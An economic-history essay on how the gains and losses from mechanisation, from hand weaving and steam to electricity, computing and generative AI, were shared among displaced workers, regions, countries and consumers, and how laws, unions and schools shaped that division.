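None of these studies shows a displaced group regaining what it had lost. The hand weavers clearly did not, and the older telephone operators were still worse off after ten years. There is too little evidence on individual threshers and routine workers to tell whether they recovered.

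Later cohorts did better, but only those who came after the operators clearly avoided most of the harm within a few years. Cotton workers waited much longer for a similar improvement. A weaver's child who went into a mill in 1830 earned more than a parent still weaving by hand, but factory workers' real pay hardly rose between about 1820 and 1850.

Mechanisation did more harm to older workers, who had more to lose and fewer years in which to learn another job. The harm also depended on how long people expected to stay in the job. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, often to marry, so most would soon have left anyway. Ten years later, only about two-fifths of the operators and the women matched with them had paid work of any kind. Automation would probably do more harm in an occupation that people expect to keep for forty years.

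Displaced workers also fared better when there was other work nearby that was open to them. Farm labourers could find jobs in factory towns, but manufacturing cities offered young women few replacements for switchboard jobs. In Lancashire, the growing industry was the one replacing the weavers, and its employers preferred to hire cheaper workers.

It is unclear whether workers fare better when mechanisation is slow. Mechanical switching took nearly sixty years to reach all of AT&T's network. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain that the company had built much of its business around telephone operators, and that the machines were at first profitable only in larger markets. Cities therefore lost operator jobs at different times. The switch in each city took only minutes, but AT&T needed two or three years to prepare for it, and turnover was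 high enough for some of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people.

Hand weaving also declined slowly, but this did not protect the weavers. The telephone company decided how many operators to hire, so when demand fell there were fewer jobs and young women looked for other work. Nobody controlled entry to weaving, so when demand fell short, pay dropped instead, and a family could still send another child to the loom. Between 1806 and 1820, the number of hand weavers rose by 56,000 while their pay fell by more than half.

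## Which regions and countries gained

Displaced workers recovered better where they could reach other jobs, so it mattered where a new technology created jobs. Steam created most of its jobs near coal.

### Coalfields and railways

Before the railways, carting coal about ten miles by road could double its price. In *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (2014), Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke compared how fast cities near coal and far from it grew once coal-burning technology spread. They estimate that coal accounts for at least 60 per cent of the growth of European city populations between 1750 and 1900. Because growing cities might have dug more mines, they also used distance to Carboniferous rocks, which hold most of Europe's coal. City size is a guide to where the jobs went but a poor guide to pay, since a coal town could attract many newcomers without wages rising.

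Railways widened the area in which an engine was worth buying. *Networks of Change* (Savini, Le Chapelain and colleagues, 2026) tracks steam engines in 89 French departments (administrative districts) every year from 1840 to 1911. The first and last departments to adopt steam in earnest did so more than half a century apart. An extra 100 kilometres of railway was associated with about six more engines per 10,000 inhabitants around 1865 and more than nine by 1900. Cheaper access to coal mattered throughout, but being close to engineering schools mattered only from the 1890s, when engines had become more complicated. The paper also cites research on business taxes which found that the gap between richer and poorer departments widened until about 1890, after which the poorer ones began to catch up.

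### A French reversal

Some places that gained early may have lost later. In *Flowers of Evil?*, Franck and Galor (2018) asked whether French departments that used a lot of steam in the early 1860s were still better off in the 2000s. Departments may have bought engines because they were already prosperous, so they used two instrumental variables for steam adoption.

Places had about half as much steam power for each extra 100 kilometres they were from Fresnes-sur-Escaut, a distance the French wage studies also used. Industry also drew fewer people and less money where autumn temperatures in 1856–59 strayed far from normal, because wheat prices rose there and farming became more profitable.

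| | 1860 | 1901 | 1930 | 2001–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output per head for each extra 1 per cent of steam power in 1860–65 | +0.10% | +0.23% | +0.10% | −0.06% |
| Implied effect of having twice the steam power | 7% richer | 17% richer | 7% richer | 4% poorer |

They attribute this to schooling. Early steam industries, especially textiles, employed mostly unskilled people, so families in steam districts had less reason to keep their children in education. Later, firms that needed educated staff went elsewhere, which gave the next generation even less reason to study. In 2010, a department that had twice as much steam power as another in the 1860s had about 5 per cent fewer of its men aged 18 to 24 in education.

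Franck and Galor studied more than 2,100 people who lived where they were born but whose parents came from another department, to separate habits passed down in families from the effect of living in an old industrial district. People whose parents came from steam-heavy departments were more likely to have taken vocational courses, even compared with others born in the same department whose parents did similar work. Franck and Galor also tested whether strong unions, tariffs, war damage, the departure of educated people or other factors explained the decline, and none did. Savini and colleagues cite broadly similar research on Prussia, where districts that stayed with water power kept craft skills that later helped them to industrialise.

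The evidence for the reversal is much weaker than the evidence for the early gain. In a plain comparison, departments with more steam in the 1860s were slightly richer in 2001–05. Once the study allows for geography and early town growth, there is no clear difference. Departments with more steam appear poorer only when the study uses distance and weather as proxies for steam. The effect on modern income is no longer statistically significant when Franck and Galor also allow for literacy and universities before industrialisation, which they can do for fewer departments.

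Distance from Fresnes, a village in the northern coalfield, may also capture more than the spread of engines. Le Chapelain and Wilke (2025), in *Spatial patterns of steam technology diffusion in nineteenth-century France*, found that steam adoption in a department was influenced by adoption in its close neighbours, but found no such influence over longer distances. Engines could still have spread across the country one neighbour at a time. But if access to coal and railways mainly determined where engines were adopted, distance from Fresnes partly measures that access, and the later closure of mines and mills would have hurt the departments near Fresnes for reasons unrelated to schooling.

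Even at face value, the estimates describe a large gain lasting at least seventy years, followed by a smaller loss for people born much later. They measure output where it was produced, so they leave out the transfers from richer parts of France that partly support a pensioner in an old mill town, and they count a miner's granddaughter who moved to Paris as a Parisian.

### Power lines and poor states

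Electricity could travel by wire, so factories using it did not need to be near coal. It still reached densely populated areas first. In 1930 most American homes in towns and cities had it, but only about one farm in ten did. A mile of rural line might serve two or three farms, and private companies rarely thought that worth the cost.

US federal loans for rural power lines began in 1935, and economists have compared counties that got more of this money with counties that got less or none. Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback, in *Flip the Switch* (2015), found that the loans raised crop output and limited the fall in farmland values in the late 1930s but did much less for the rest of the local economy. Joshua Lewis and Edson Severnini tracked the grid's spread from 1930 to 1960 in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (2020). Counties that got power early kept more farm workers,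 had higher property values, and grew faster for decades after the whole country was connected.

Higher land values benefited landowners. A tenant farmer might have had better light and a water pump but then paid a higher rent, so part of the measured gain did not go to the people doing the work.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency created in 1933, built dams and sold cheap power in one of the poorest parts of the South. Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti's *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (2014) compares the counties it served with similar ones elsewhere, including places where Congress had not approved a proposed agency of the same kind. Farm employment in the valley rose, then fell back when the subsidies ended. Factory employment kept growing long afterwards, which raised incomes because factories paid more than farms.

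Kline and Moretti estimate that losses elsewhere in the country cancelled the Tennessee Valley's gains from firms clustering together. Clustered firms can make one another more productive by sharing suppliers and skilled workers, so a factory that moves to Tennessee brings these benefits to its new neighbours and takes them away from its old ones. The Tennessee Valley Authority's dams and roads also directly raised national productivity, by enough to cover their cost. Kitchens studied the agency's electricity separately from its other work and found much weaker effects on county growth, so the power may have mattered less than the programme as a whole.

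The benefits of an early start also seem to have lasted longer with electricity than with steam. In *The Power of Hydroelectric Dams* (2014), Severnini finds that American counties with dams built before 1950 continued to pull ahead of other counties after better transmission lines had removed most of their price advantage. In *The Long-Run Gains from the Early Adoption of Electricity* (2021), Björn Brey finds that Swiss districts that adopted electricity early are still richer, and attributes this to schooling, which Franck and Galor think steam damaged.

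The income gap between poorer and richer American states narrowed by about 1.8 per cent a year from 1880 to 1980, according to Peter Ganong and Daniel Shoag's *Why Has Regional Income Convergence in the U.S. Declined?* (2017). At that rate, the gap halves in 38 years.

The spread of electricity only loosely matches the timing of regional convergence. Incomes began converging when there was almost no electricity, and in 1929, after a decade of rapid factory electrification, income per head in the Southeast was still only about half the national average. By 1980 it was well over four-fifths. Francesco Caselli and Wilbur Coleman attribute most of the South's progress to people leaving farms for better-paid work and to farm pay catching up with other pay. Gaggl and colleagues link electrification to this move off farms before 1940, so electricity probably helped, as did wartime factories, federal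 spending, and the departure of millions of Southerners for the North and West.

### Computing and the educated city

The catching-up slowed after about 1980. Ganong and Shoag find that from 1990 to 2010 it ran at less than half its historical speed. Christopher Berry and Edward Glaeser showed in *The Divergence of Human Capital Levels across Cities* (2005) that, over the same decades, cities that started with more graduates added them faster, and the extra pay from working in such a city grew. Nathaniel Baum-Snow and Ronni Pavan, in *Inequality and City Size* (2013), attribute at least 23 per cent of the rise in American wage inequality between 1979 and 2007 to pay gaps widening faster in larger cities than in smaller ones.

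*The Internet and Local Wages* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2012) compared wage growth across American counties between 1995 and 2000 with local firms' investment in advanced internet technology, meaning uses well beyond email and browsing. The study used data on nearly 87,000 private firms with more than 100 employees, according to CFI.co's *What has the Internet Done for the Economy?* (2012). Only 163 of roughly 3,000 counties showed a link between this investment and growth in wages and jobs.

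In 163 US counties that had more than 150,000 people and were in the top quarter for income and education before 1995, wages rose by 28 per cent in five years, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere. Forman and colleagues find that advanced internet use explains over half of the difference. Firms in the other counties also bought the technology, but wages there grew no faster where firms bought more of it.

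The estimate covers the years of the dot-com boom, when investors were putting money into the same cities, partly out of speculation. Firms there may also have invested because they expected to grow. These factors make it harder to explain why the other counties showed no link. If the technology alone raised pay, there should have been at least a weak link in small towns too.

Housing costs offer a competing explanation for the end of income convergence, one that doesn't involve computers. For a century poor workers moved to rich states, which raised pay in the places they left and held it down where they arrived. Ganong and Shoag show that house prices in rich areas then rose so much that an unskilled worker could earn more by moving and still be worse off after paying rent. Convergence has mostly stopped where building rules are strict but has continued where they are loose.

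The two explanations fit together. Computing may have raised pay in places such as San Francisco, while the housing shortage there kept other people from moving in to earn it. In that case, a large part of the gain went to people who already owned homes near the offices. San Francisco property owners did well, whereas British landowners had lost ground in the steam age.

### India and the cotton machines

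Before mechanisation, India was the world's main exporter of cotton cloth. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that India made about a quarter of the world's manufactures in 1750 and about 2 per cent in 1900. Much of that fall reflects growth elsewhere, which can shrink a country's share even if its output doesn't fall. But India also lost work to imports, which supplied more than half of its cloth by about 1880.

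Indian hand spinners had little chance of competing with British machines. Stephen Broadberry and Bishnupriya Gupta, in *Lancashire, India, and Shifting Competitive Advantage in Cotton Textiles* (2009), estimate that British wages in the early eighteenth century were more than four times Indian wages, which gave British firms a strong reason to save labour. By the 1790s British spinning machines needed less than a hundredth of the labour of hand spinning, a saving too large for India's lower wages to offset. Expensive raw cotton delayed Britain's full advantage until after the Napoleonic Wars.

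Amiya Bagchi estimated that in part of Bihar, in eastern India, the share of people who lived by industry fell from 18.6 per cent around 1810 to 8.5 per cent in 1901. Critics doubt the survey behind the earlier figure. Weavers fared better than spinners because they could buy cheap machine-made yarn.

David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson argue in *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th Century India* (2008) that India's textile industry began to decline before Lancashire was much of a threat. In their account, grain prices rose as the Mughal empire broke up and droughts became more frequent. Employers had to pay weavers more so that they could eat, and Indian cloth lost its price advantage abroad. They blame British competition for the larger losses after about 1810. Britain had earlier kept Indian cloth out of its own market, but India under British rule could not protect its spinners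 in the same way.

Indian entrepreneurs opened cotton mills in Bombay in the 1850s with equipment much like Lancashire's, but they got far less out of it. Gregory Clark calculated in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (1987) that by 1910 one New England mill worker did as much work as nearly six Indian ones. Clark attributed the difference to local working culture, but other historians dispute this.

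### Arriving sooner, used less

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, found that countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. They estimate that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, used data on 25 technologies in 139 countries to separate when a technology arrives in a country (the adoption lag) from how heavily the country then uses it (the intensity of use). A longer lag shifts the curve of a technology's use over time to the right, as when a country's telephone lines follow the American curve thirty years late. Lower intensity shifts the curve down, as when a country ends up with a third as many lines as its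 income would predict. They measure intensity relative to 17 "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan.

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag, in years | Use in the average country (Western countries = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mule spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
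| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

According to fitted trends, a technology invented in 1820 reached non-Western countries about 42 years later than Western ones, while one invented in 1983 arrived only three or four years later. Over the same period, intensity of use in non-Western countries fell from 55 to about 24 per cent of the Western level. So a poor country today may get the internet almost as soon as a rich one but have few firms that make much use of it.

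Long delays in adopting new technology reduced incomes far more once technology began to improve quickly. When the best available methods improve by 0.2 per cent a year, as in Comin and Mestieri's model before 1765, a country 42 years behind is about 8 per cent poorer than it would be without the delay. When they improve by 2 per cent a year, the same delay leaves it with well under half the income it would otherwise have. Poor countries could therefore fall far behind in the nineteenth century without becoming any slower to adopt new technology.

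Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the gap widened by a factor of about 3.9. Comin and Mestieri's model uses only adoption lags and intensity of use. In it the gap widens by a factor of 2.95, which they describe as about 75 per cent of the actual increase. Differences in lags explain half of the model's divergence in the nineteenth century, and intensity of use explains its divergence in the twentieth. If intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the model's income gap would have been almost the same in 2000 as in 1820.

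The calculation does not show why poor countries use technologies less, and low income must itself be part of the reason. To allow for this, the calculation assumes that demand for a technology grows in step with national income. If demand grows faster than income, as the study's own data suggest, the share explained drops from 75 to 67 per cent. The downward trend in intensity is also a loose fit. It accounts for only 11 per cent of the variation among non-Western countries, and the table shows a wider gap for cars than for computers.

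Fink, Menéndez and Raffo's *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026) extended the data to 31 technologies and found that the gap in use has narrowed for those invented after 1990. But the only technologies in that group are the second, third and fourth generations of mobile networks, and the figures count everyone within range of a signal, even people without a phone. The gap has returned for 5G, at least for now. In 2023, 12 per cent of Africans had access to it, compared with 74 per cent of Europeans, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. WIPO also notes that generative AI had users in virtually every country within days, so any gap there will be in use rather than access.

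### How long gaps take to close

American states between 1880 and 1980 are the best example of gaps closing by themselves. People and money moved freely among them. Public spending on the rural loans and the dams also helped, but poorer states had begun catching up half a century before either. The catching-up nearly stalled when housing costs made it harder to move, even though wages in the rich cities were more attractive than ever.

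Borders restrict movement between countries, and the income gap between them widened for most of two centuries. Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You report in *Converging to Convergence* (2021) that poorer countries have on average grown faster than richer ones since about 2000, closing the gap by roughly 0.7 per cent a year in the decade to 2015. If that pace held, which is optimistic, halving the gap would take about a century. In Comin and Mestieri's simulation, growth rates in rich and poor countries become roughly equal by 2100, but equal growth would leave the income ratio unchanged.

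Even at the American pace, someone who started work at 20 in a state with half the income of its richer neighbours, and stayed there, would have been 58 by the time half the gap had closed.

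## What people gained as consumers

A worker in a poor region whose pay never rose could still buy cheaper cloth, ride on a train and, later, read by electric light. Wage series record little of this, so they may understate how widely the gains spread. Lower prices also benefit pensioners, the unemployed and buyers in other countries, and nobody has to bargain to get them.

### What a lower price is worth

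Economists measure a buyer's gain as consumer surplus, which Nguyen defines in *What is generative AI worth?* as the difference between the most a person would pay for something and the price they pay. Suppose four people would pay at most 10, 8, 6 and 4 shillings for a length of cloth. At a price of 7 shillings, the first two buy it, and their surplus is 3 + 1 = 4 shillings. If a new machine cuts the price to 3 shillings, all four buy, and the surplus rises to 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 16 shillings, a gain of 12 shillings for buyers without any change in wages.

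A cruder measure, which historians call the social saving, is the price cut of 4 shillings multiplied by all four lengths of cloth, or 16 shillings. This overstates the gain because two of the buyers would not have paid the old price of 7 shillings.

Consumers can gain from machines used in other countries. Much of the gain from British cotton machinery went abroad as export prices fell, for example to Indian families who paid less for clothing.

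### How much innovators kept

William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated how much of the value of innovation American firms outside farming kept between 1948 and 2001. He compared the fall in production costs with firms' profits above a normal return, which is what investors could have earned on similar capital elsewhere. If a firm's costs fall by $10 a unit and it cuts its price by $9, buyers get $9 of the saving at once and the last dollar when rivals copy the method and undercut the firm.

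William Nordhaus estimates that innovators at first keep about 7 per cent of the saving and lose about a fifth of that advantage each year. Over an innovation's life, they keep 2.2 per cent of its value.

The estimate that innovators kept 2.2 per cent of the gains is the best single number for the optimists, but it doesn't show how owners and workers split the rest. The other 97.8 per cent includes whatever went to landlords and the owners of ordinary capital, and people who spend more get more of it.

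The estimate also stops in 2001, before most of the fall in labour's share that some economists attribute to dominant firms. The table shows how lasting market power would change the estimate, assuming that an innovation's benefit lasts for ever, that people discount future gains by 9 per cent a year, and that productivity grows by 1.5 per cent a year. With Nordhaus's two figures, these assumptions reproduce his 2.2 per cent.

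| Share of the saving kept at first | Advantage lost each year | Innovators' share of the whole value | Above-normal profits as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| 7% | 5% | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 5% | 12.9% | 6.0% |

Even in the bottom row, buyers get seven-eighths of the lifetime value of innovation. But the transfer of income to owners in that case is large, at 6 per cent of output every year, because innovators take their share early while much of the buyers' gain comes far in the future.

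How quickly firms lose their advantage probably varies a lot. The plants that Kehrig and Vincent followed usually lost theirs within five to eight years, which is close to Nordhaus's rate. A firm whose social network or operating system is hard for customers to leave may keep its advantage for decades. Nordhaus's figure looks reasonable for post-war American business as a whole, but much less reliable for firms like these.

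### The price of light

Standard price indices miss some of what buyers gain. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus priced light itself instead of candles and bulbs. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 9 kilograms of wood, then sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and measured the light with a meter. This let him calculate how long people in different periods had to work for 1,000 lumen-hours, about what a 70-watt filament bulb gives off in an hour. *Lighting costs near nothing now*, on Human Progress, a website that promotes optimism about progress, gives his results as 5.4 hours of work in 1800, 13 minutes in 1900 and less than half a second in 1992.

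Nordhaus estimates that conventional indices overstate the growth in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. The error comes from how statisticians handle new products. Suppose a candle gives one unit of light for a penny, and then a lamp arrives that gives ten units for twopence. When shoppers switch, statisticians start tracking the price of the lamp, but they never count the fall in the price of a unit of light from a penny to a fifth of a penny.

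Few products improved as much as light. If a family spends 3 per cent of its budget on light, cheaper light can save it at most that 3 per cent, and any further gain must come from using more light. Poor families spent most of their money on food and rent, which, unlike light, did not become thousands of times cheaper.

### Time saved on Victorian railways

An hour saved on a journey to see relatives makes people better off but adds nothing to GDP, as Leunig (2006) points out in *Time is Money*. The paper uses old timetables to estimate how much time trains saved passengers in England and Wales. Measured in a straight line between towns, trains averaged 20 miles an hour in 1850 and 28 in 1910, compared with 7.8 for coaches and 2.5 for walkers. Without trains, most third-class passengers would have walked. In 1865 they spent £4.6 million on fares but saved time worth £10.6 million.

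Without trains, the rail journeys of 1912 would have taken 5 billion more hours, about the working time of 1.8 million people. Leunig estimates the social saving, including cheaper fares for better-off travellers, at 14 per cent of that year's national income. The consumer surplus was lower, at about 6 per cent, because many people travelled only once it had become quick and cheap. Railway investors did poorly by comparison, with an average return of under 4 per cent a year from 1872 until the First World War, while passengers' surplus averaged 3.7 per cent of GDP.

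These estimates depend on what an hour was worth to passengers. If third-class passengers in 1912 earned only the average working-class wage, the time saved was worth 16 per cent less.

The railways are the best example of a gain to consumers, but their benefits also took decades to reach most people. First- and second-class passengers initially received almost all of the benefits, and third-class passengers did not get about half until the mid-1890s. Even third-class passengers earned about twice the average working-class hourly wage in the 1860s. An hour's average working-class pay bought about three miles of travel in 1865 and about ten in 1912. Companies began to offer the third class better trains and lower fares from about 1870, partly because of new laws and the threat of a government takeover.

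### Digital services that cost nothing

Search engines, maps and social networks are mostly free to use, so GDP records little of their value to users. Economists estimate this value by offering people money to do without them. For *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries whether they would leave Facebook for a month for a sum between $5 and $100, and told them the offer might be real. The median user wanted $31. Users also ranked ten digital services by how much they would miss them, so the researchers could estimate the value of the other nine relative to Facebook.

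The ten services were worth an estimated $2.52 trillion a year, about 6 per cent of the countries' combined GDP, and poorer users gained more relative to their incomes. Facebook, the one service for which people faced a real offer, accounts for only about a tenth of the total. Five of the eight authors worked at Meta during the research, and Meta owns three of the services.

Counting free digital services and better smartphones would noticeably raise estimates of how fast living standards grow. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimate in *GDP-B* (2023) that Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and better smartphones about 0.63. The smartphone figure comes from an experiment in a Dutch university laboratory, so it is a rough guide at best. Taken at face value, it is about twice the gap of 0.3 points a year between growth in American productivity and growth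 in typical pay in 2004–19. Counting these gains would not close that gap, because they would have to be added to output as well as to workers' living standards.

The amount people want for giving up a service already reflects what they dislike about it, such as its advertising, but not the harm done by other people using it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), found that American students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for a month while their friends kept it, yet would have paid about $28 for everyone, including themselves, to give it up. A product can therefore have a large consumer surplus even if many of its users wish it did not exist.

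The newest estimates cover chatbots. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users in March 2026 how much money they would accept to give up AI tools for a month, although this time the offers were hypothetical. The average was $124.50, which implies a total of $172 billion a year, and Nguyen puts the total at $183 billion by July. The median was only $11.40, as a minority of users who value the tools very highly raise the average. In an earlier survey presented by Collis, 28 per cent of users refused $150 a month and 12 per cent refused $400. The average was $98, and the users who refused $150 account for more than nine-tenths of it.

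### Costs that prices leave out

Price indices also miss things that got worse. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney, in *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* (1998), estimate that life expectancy at birth in Britain's large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, and did not rise above its 1820s level until the 1870s. Real wages were rising for most of that time, so many families earned more while living in places where their children were more likely to die.

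Adult height reflects food and illness in childhood. *Height, Health and History* (Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory, 1990) used military records to show that British men born around the middle of the nineteenth century were shorter than those born in the 1820s. *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle* (Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz, 2017) objects that most recruits were volunteers. If civilian jobs improved, taller and healthier men may have stayed out of the army, making recruits shorter even if the population was not. The death records are stronger evidence because they do not depend on who chose to enlist.

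People also worked longer. In *Time and Work in England 1750–1830* (2000), Hans-Joachim Voth used court witnesses' accounts of their day to estimate that the working year grew by more than a fifth, largely because people stopped taking Mondays and religious holidays off. Anyone who counts the hours saved by railways as a gain must count these extra working hours as a loss. Suppose a labourer's year lengthens from 2,700 to 3,300 hours. Leunig values an hour of ordinary leisure at half the wage, so the 600 lost hours are worth 300 hours' pay, or 9 per cent of the labourer's new yearly income. The time saved by railways made up for some of this loss, but it went mostly to later generations.

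Poorer households also gain less when innovators concentrate on what richer households buy. Xavier Jaravel, in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (2019), found that prices in American shops rose about 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly between 2004 and 2015 for households earning over $100,000 than for those earning under $30,000. Spending by the rich was growing faster, so firms developed more products for them and competed harder on price. Free digital services are an exception, since neither rich nor poor households pay for them.

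### Why cheaper goods do not replace a lost wage

New technology sometimes helped displaced workers directly as consumers. In 1840 an officer of the Manchester and Leeds railway told Parliament that most of its third-class passengers were handloom weavers who would otherwise have walked to Manchester once a week, and that the train saved each of them at least half a day. Weavers' weekly pay had fallen by 165d between 1806 and 1830, to 75d. At that rate, half a day of a six-day week was worth about 6d, before subtracting the fare.

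Today, too, the consumer gain is much smaller than the loss of a job. For someone earning $20 an hour, the average value of a month of AI tools is about six hours' pay and the median value is about 34 minutes' pay, while losing the job would cost about $3,500 a month. People also cannot spend consumer surplus, the difference between what they would have paid for something and what they did pay, on rent. Sometimes prices do not fall at all, as when telephone operators were displaced and calls did not get cheaper.

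When a machine makes goods cheaper, many people gain a little, while the few workers it displaces lose a lot. Suppose a machine saves each of 1,000 households $2 a week, and ten workers lose jobs that paid $100 a week. The households gain $2,000 a week and the workers lose $1,000, a net gain of $1,000. Each of the ten workers is $98 a week worse off, even after saving $2 on goods. Half of the households' savings would be enough to compensate them, but lower prices do not transfer any of that money to them.

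## Laws, unions, schools and the division of the gains

New machines can benefit buyers through lower prices without anyone planning it. Governments and unions have also deliberately changed who gained from the machines, through changes to who could strike, who could vote, how long mills ran and how many children finished high school. These changes often happened together, during a war or a depression, so historians struggle to tell which of them affected pay.

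### Britain: most reforms came after pay had risen

British real pay rose clearly in the 1840s. Most of the reforms that people credit with spreading the gains of industry came later.

| Reform | Date | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the Combination Acts | 1824, narrowed in 1825 | Workers could bargain together over pay and hours |
| First Reform Act | 1832 | About one man in five could vote |
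| Factory Acts | 1833, 1844, 1847 | Limits on children's, then women's, hours in textile mills |
| Second Reform Act | 1867 | About one man in three could vote |
| Elementary Education Act | 1870, attendance compulsory from 1880 | Local boards built schools with public money |
| Trade Union Act | 1871 | Unions gained legal protection |
| End of criminal penalties for breach of contract | 1875 | Workers could quit without risking prison |

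Acemoglu and Johnson credit wider voting rights, stronger unions and new kinds of work for the more even sharing of gains after about 1850. They base this on the order of events and do not test it.

The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to agree to press for higher pay. The authorities did not enforce the law against employers who made similar agreements. The Acts were in force during the flattest years for wages, but output per worker rose by only about 2 per cent between 1800 and 1820, so unions would have had little to win. On Crafts's figures, labour's share was almost the same in 1840 as in 1820, so repealing the Acts had no lasting effect on it.

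#### Prison for quitting

The best British evidence concerns Master and Servant law, under which a worker who left before a contract ended committed a crime, while an employer who broke the contract faced only a civil claim. In *Coercive contract enforcement*, Naidu and Yuchtman (2013) studied how employers used this law and what happened to wages when Parliament removed the criminal penalties in 1875. The older statutes most clearly covered farm workers, and Parliament extended the penalties in a series of acts as new industries grew, according to the paper's appendix.

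Suppose a spinner signs on for a year at 20 shillings a week. Ten weeks later the price of yarn jumps and a nearby mill offers 24. If leaving could mean prison, the spinner stays, and the employer saves 168 shillings over the remaining 42 weeks. The spinner may benefit too, because a yearly contract also protects pay in a slump. In Naidu and Yuchtman's model, employers offer this insurance and use the courts to stop workers leaving in good times.

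The data fit the model. Prosecutions rose when demand for textiles, iron and coal rose and workers had most reason to leave. After 1875 wages rose more in counties that had prosecuted more workers, and wages everywhere began to follow demand more closely. Counties with many prosecutions were also industrial and may have done well for other reasons, and unions gained new legal rights in the same few years. Even so, the closer link between wages and demand is hard to explain except by workers' new freedom to leave.

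This is direct evidence that British law held down some workers' pay. The law cannot explain the national pattern, since pay had risen for decades while the penalties were still in force. Repeal took a long campaign. The historian Christopher Frank describes how trade unions, a few radical solicitors and the Chartists, who wanted votes for all men, fought the penalties in the courts and in politics in the mid-nineteenth century.

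#### Mill hours, votes, unions and schools

The Factory Acts benefited workers more through shorter hours than through higher pay. The 1833 act limited people aged 13 to 17 to 69 hours a week, and by 1850 the limit for them and for women was 60. Having fewer children in the mills should also have raised adults' pay a little, though families that depended on their children's wages lost income at once. Clark Nardinelli argued in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) that child labour in textile mills was already declining and that the law only hastened it. Howard Marvel, in *Factory Regulation* (1977), noted that the 1833 act hurt the owners of water-powered mills most, because they ran long hours to make up for days when the river was low. On this reading, a law to protect children also gave the owners of steam-powered mills an advantage.

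Extending the vote could change the division of income through taxes and public spending, but it took a long time to do so. Toke Aidt, Martin Daunton and Jayasri Dutta found in *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise in England and Wales* (2010) that towns at first spent less on public amenities as small ratepayers, who disliked paying for them, gained the vote. Spending rose only after the vote had spread further.

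Unions raised their members' pay. Timothy Hatton, George Boyer and Roy Bailey, in *The Union Wage Effect in Late Nineteenth Century Britain* (1994), estimated that members earned about 15 to 20 per cent more than similar non-members around 1890. But even in 1900 only about one worker in eight belonged to a union, so this raised average pay by about 2 per cent. In Allen's series, pay grew about a quarter more than output per worker between 1860 and 1900. Unions could account for most of this extra growth only if they also raised pay where they had no members, and cheap American grain is a simpler explanation for much of it.

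State schools came later still. By 1841 about two-thirds of English bridegrooms could sign their names, thanks mostly to church and private schools. In *The Socioeconomic Return to Primary Schooling in Victorian England* (2006), Jason Long traced boys from the 1851 census to the 1881 census and found that schooling modestly improved their later occupations.

### American schools and the education race

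Schools did more to narrow pay gaps in the United States. In 1910 fewer than one in ten young Americans finished high school, and by 1940 about half did, because thousands of local districts had taxed themselves to build schools. Goldin and Katz (2007) argue in *The Race between Education and Technology* that this "high school movement" played a key part in narrowing pay gaps between 1915 and 1980. In their account, new technology keeps raising the demand for educated workers while schools raise the supply, and the extra pay those workers earn shrinks when supply grows faster than demand.

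Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, test this on a century of data with a short formula:

log (graduates' pay ÷ high-school leavers' pay) = (demand − supply) ÷ 1.62

Supply is the logarithm of the ratio of college-educated to less-educated workers, and demand is a matching index of how much employers want college-educated workers. The 1.62 is an estimate of how easily employers can replace one group with the other. If demand grows by 3 per cent a year and supply by 2, the relative pay of college-educated workers grows by 1 ÷ 1.62, or about 0.6 per cent a year.

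| Approximate per cent a year | Supply of graduates | Implied demand for graduates | Graduates' relative pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–39 | 2.57 | 1.66 | −0.56 |
| 1939–59 | 2.63 | 1.80 | −0.51 |
| 1959–79 | 3.51 | 3.63 | +0.07 |
| 1979–99 | 2.28 | 4.21 | +1.19 |
| 1999–2017 | 1.96 | 2.28 | +0.20 |

In 1979 American graduates earned about 49 per cent more than high-school leavers, and in 2017 about 96 per cent more. Autor and colleagues attribute 62 per cent of the premium's turn from falling to rising after 1979 to slower growth in the supply of graduates. Americans born in 1951 had spent almost six more years in education than those born in 1876, but those born in 1987 had spent only 1.1 more than those born in 1951. If supply had kept growing after 1979 at its average pace of the previous forty years, the premium in 2017 would have been about 57 per cent, according to the formula.

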